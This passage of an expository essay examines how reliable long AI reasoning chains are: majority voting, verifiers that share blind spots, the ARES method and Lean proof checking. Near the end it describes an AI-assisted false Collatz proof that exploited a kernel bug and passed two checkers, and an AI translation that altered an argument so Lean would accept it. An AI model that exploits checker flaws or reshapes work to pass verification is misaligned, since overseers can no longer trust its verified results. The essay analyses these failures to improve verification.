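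Every prompt included the strategy, so the result shows that a model can carry out a plan reliably. A short program could solve the puzzle without a language model. Tasks with no known strategy, or with steps that nobody can list in advance, need more than reliable execution.

### When every vote makes the same mistake

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces each must swap places on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Here too, the prompt contained the strategy, the model made one move per call, and an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted.

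With this method, the model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, 16% with n = 12, and none with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time and usually gave the same wrong answer.

Voting makes such a step less reliable. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong answer gets 60%, the right answer is chosen 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and only 2% of the time when it is ten. One such step is enough to make the whole solution fail, however reliable the other steps are. GPT-5.2, for example, solved the puzzle with n = 14 every time and with n = 16 in 96% of runs, but never with n = 15.

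Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to look ahead when the first votes on a move disagree. Their program asks the model to write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position or the previous one, and then takes a vote on the disputed move using these longer answers. A bad move may cause visible trouble a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 100% with n = 11, 56% with n = 12 and 76% with n = 13. But if the first votes all agree, the program accepts the move immediately, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

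The hard steps were largely different for different models, which suggests mixing models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much this could help in another setting. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to misleading questions. Asking the same model again was almost useless. The median correlation between a model's repeated judgments was 1.00, and taking the majority of three barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. (These are correlations between underlying scores, which Li and Hai estimate from the yes-or-no votes.)

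Any positive correlation of this kind limits what a majority can achieve. If each judge is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the error of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error of about 14%, however many of them vote. With independent judges, the error would fall to zero.

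Voting probably worked so well on the Towers of Hanoi because the model's mistakes were mostly random slips. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong both times. That rules out a large overlap in errors, but there could still be a rare step that the model usually gets wrong, and one such step is enough to make a million-step task fail. On a question of fact, a model that has learned something false will repeat it in most of its answers, so a large lead in the votes is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

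### Adding a verifier

Another option is to have a verifier judge each step and to retry the steps it rejects. Suppose 2% of a model's steps are wrong, and the verifier passes every correct step and one in ten wrong steps. Of 1,000 steps, the verifier passes all 980 correct ones and two of the 20 wrong ones. An accepted step is therefore wrong with probability 2/982, or about 0.2%. If errors are independent, 100 accepted steps are all correct with probability (980/982)^100, or about 82%, compared with 13% without the verifier.

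A verifier multiplies the odds that a step is right by the share of right steps it passes divided by the share of wrong steps it passes. Before verification, those odds are 49 to 1. The verifier passes right steps ten times as often as wrong ones, so the odds for an accepted step are 490 to 1. If it also rejected one right step in ten, the ratio would be nine, and the chance that all 100 steps are right would still be about 80%. Passing wrong steps does more damage than rejecting right ones, which mostly wastes time. To reach 95% for the 100 steps, a verifier that passes every right step can pass only about one wrong step in 40.

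A second verifier that was equally good and made independent mistakes would raise the chance to 98%. But suppose half of the wrong steps come from a flaw the model and the verifier share, perhaps because developers trained both on similar data. The verifier passes all ten of these, plus one of the other ten.

| Verifiers | Mistakes independent of the model's | Blind spot for half the errors |
|---|---|---|
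| None | 13% | 13% |
| One | 82% | 33% |
| Two | 98% | 36% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | At most 36% |

The table gives the chance that 100 accepted steps are all correct. In the last column, the second verifier has the same blind spot as the first, so adding it hardly helps. A developer who tests the verifier on planted errors could easily miss this blind spot, because the model may not make those errors itself. The test should therefore use the model's own mistakes.

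Extra reviewers also brought small gains in a system that solves programming problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, went from one reviewer to three, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens. In their model, if each reviewer errs with probability ε and their errors have correlation ρ, the error with R reviewers can't fall below

ερ + ε^R(1 − ρ)

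Three reviewers who each err 10% of the time would all err together in 0.1% of cases if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, that would rise to about 5%.

A verifier that gives no verdict is much less dangerous than one that confidently passes a wrong step. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) develops a theory for verifiers that may time out or abstain but never certify anything false. With such verifiers, other checks can fill in some of the missing verdicts, and more rounds of checking never turn a right verdict into a wrong one. The theory excludes confidently wrong verifiers, as when a program passes all its tests but still contains a bug.

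### Judging a step by its sound predecessors

An early mistake in a chain of reasoning can also cause a verifier to wrongly accept later steps. If step 4 is false and step 5 follows from it, a verifier that reads the whole chain may pass step 5 because the inference is valid.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, introduced a method called ARES that judges each step using only the earlier steps it has found sound. This resembles coherent factuality, which removes every step that depends on a removed one, but ARES works with probabilities instead of a list of dependencies:

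1. Start with the statements given in the problem.
2. Ask a model how probable it is that the statements kept so far imply the next step.
3. Keep the step as a premise with that probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times.
5. Score each step by its average probability across the runs.

Suppose the given statements imply step 1 with probability 0.9, and step 2 certainly follows if step 1 is available but not otherwise. ARES keeps step 1 in 90% of the runs, so step 2 gets a score of about 0.9, which reflects doubt about step 1, not about the inference from it.

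For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its true average with 90% confidence. This is the "guarantee" in the paper's title. It covers the error from using a limited number of runs, but not mistakes by the model that judges the implications. If that model wrongly judges that a step follows, more runs won't correct the mistake.

You et al. tested ARES on artificial proofs made of rules such as "H3 leads to AZ". In one proof, step 7 used a rule that didn't exist, and step 8 correctly applied a real rule to the result. A model that judged the whole chain at once rejected step 7 but passed step 8, while ARES rejected both. On these proofs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES scored 0.90 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong steps. Judging the whole chain at once scored 0.63. ARES scored at least 0.89 on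 chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

ARES had little or no advantage on more natural reasoning. On PRMBench, a collection of solutions with modified steps, it scored 0.64, the same as judging the whole chain. On DeltaBench, which has long reasoning chains written by models, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 for judging each step from all the earlier ones. You et al. attribute this to natural chains having fewer inherited errors, and to the datasets not always labeling them. Across four datasets and two judging models, ARES was best in five of eight settings.

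On PRMBench, ARES with GPT-4o-mini had an average accuracy of 68%, giving equal weight to its accuracy on right steps and on wrong ones. A verifier that classified 68% of each kind correctly would accept right steps only about twice as often as wrong ones. In the earlier example, 100 accepted steps would all be right about 38% of the time. With 91% accuracy, the average for ARES on the artificial proofs, they would all be right 83% of the time. These models were small even in 2025, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

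### Proof checkers

A proof checker avoids most of these problems by accepting a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. The best-known one for mathematics today is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, whereas a Lean proof must include every one. A part of Lean called the *kernel* checks each step.

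If the kernel is correct, every step it accepts follows from what came before, so combining accepted steps with the conjunction rule adds no risk of error. Accepted lemmas can support further lemmas through any number of steps. Some doubt remains about the kernel, but it doesn't grow with every line. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a bug has let a false proof through, the proof has a 99.9% chance of being sound, regardless of its length.

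The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that Lean had checked in full. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the result has about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

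The work exposed many errors in the published proof, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Thirty-four deviations were more noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reached the theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

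The human proof was therefore like the careful book in the preface paradox. It contained errors, but they could be repaired, so the final theorem was still true. That was plausible before October, but the only way to be sure was to repair the errors.

### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because a, b and c can all be zero.

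Nobody could prove that version, so the failure would reveal the mistake. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal the error.

Many statements also depend on long definitions. About 5,600 lines of Lean define the terms in Axiom's statement, including the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is strong evidence against some mistakes. If a wrong definition left a real simple group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and Lean would not accept a proof of it. But if a definition let in something extra, the claim could still be true.

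Checking 5,600 lines is far easier than checking 43.1 million, but the small chances of error in each line still add up. If each line independently had a 0.9999 probability of being right, there would be only a 57% chance that all of them were right.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the results. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume that the whole paper was checked.

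The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument into Lean may change the argument so that Lean accepts it. They find such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The mismatch matters little to someone who needs only the theorem, as long as its formal statement is right, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the written paper can't rely on Lean having checked it.

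### Errors in the checker

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Such a bug is serious because it can let someone prove a contradiction, and therefore anything. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour after receiving a short demonstration of the bug, then reviewed the fix and released corrected versions.

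The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for that part was a translation of the kernel's. Multiplying the checkers' small error rates would have been badly misleading here. A system that searches for any proof the checkers will accept can find a rare false proof that passes all of them.

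Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble and knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. De Moura still recommends them, because this proof had to exploit two different bugs. The proof passed a week-old copy of nanoda, but nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected it.

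Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that con-leche has a proof of its own consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in that kernel. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have bugs. A version in another programming language, Rust, guards against those bugs.

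No kernel can check whether a premise about the world is true. The investor could write the argument for the loan in Lean, with last year's revenue, the total debt, the end of the lawsuit and the next repayment date as premises. If these premises guaranteed the conclusion, Lean could confirm every step of the argument. But if each premise had a probability of 0.98, the conclusion could still have an uncertainty of 0.08, and only checking the company's accounts, the court's records and the loan documents would reduce it.
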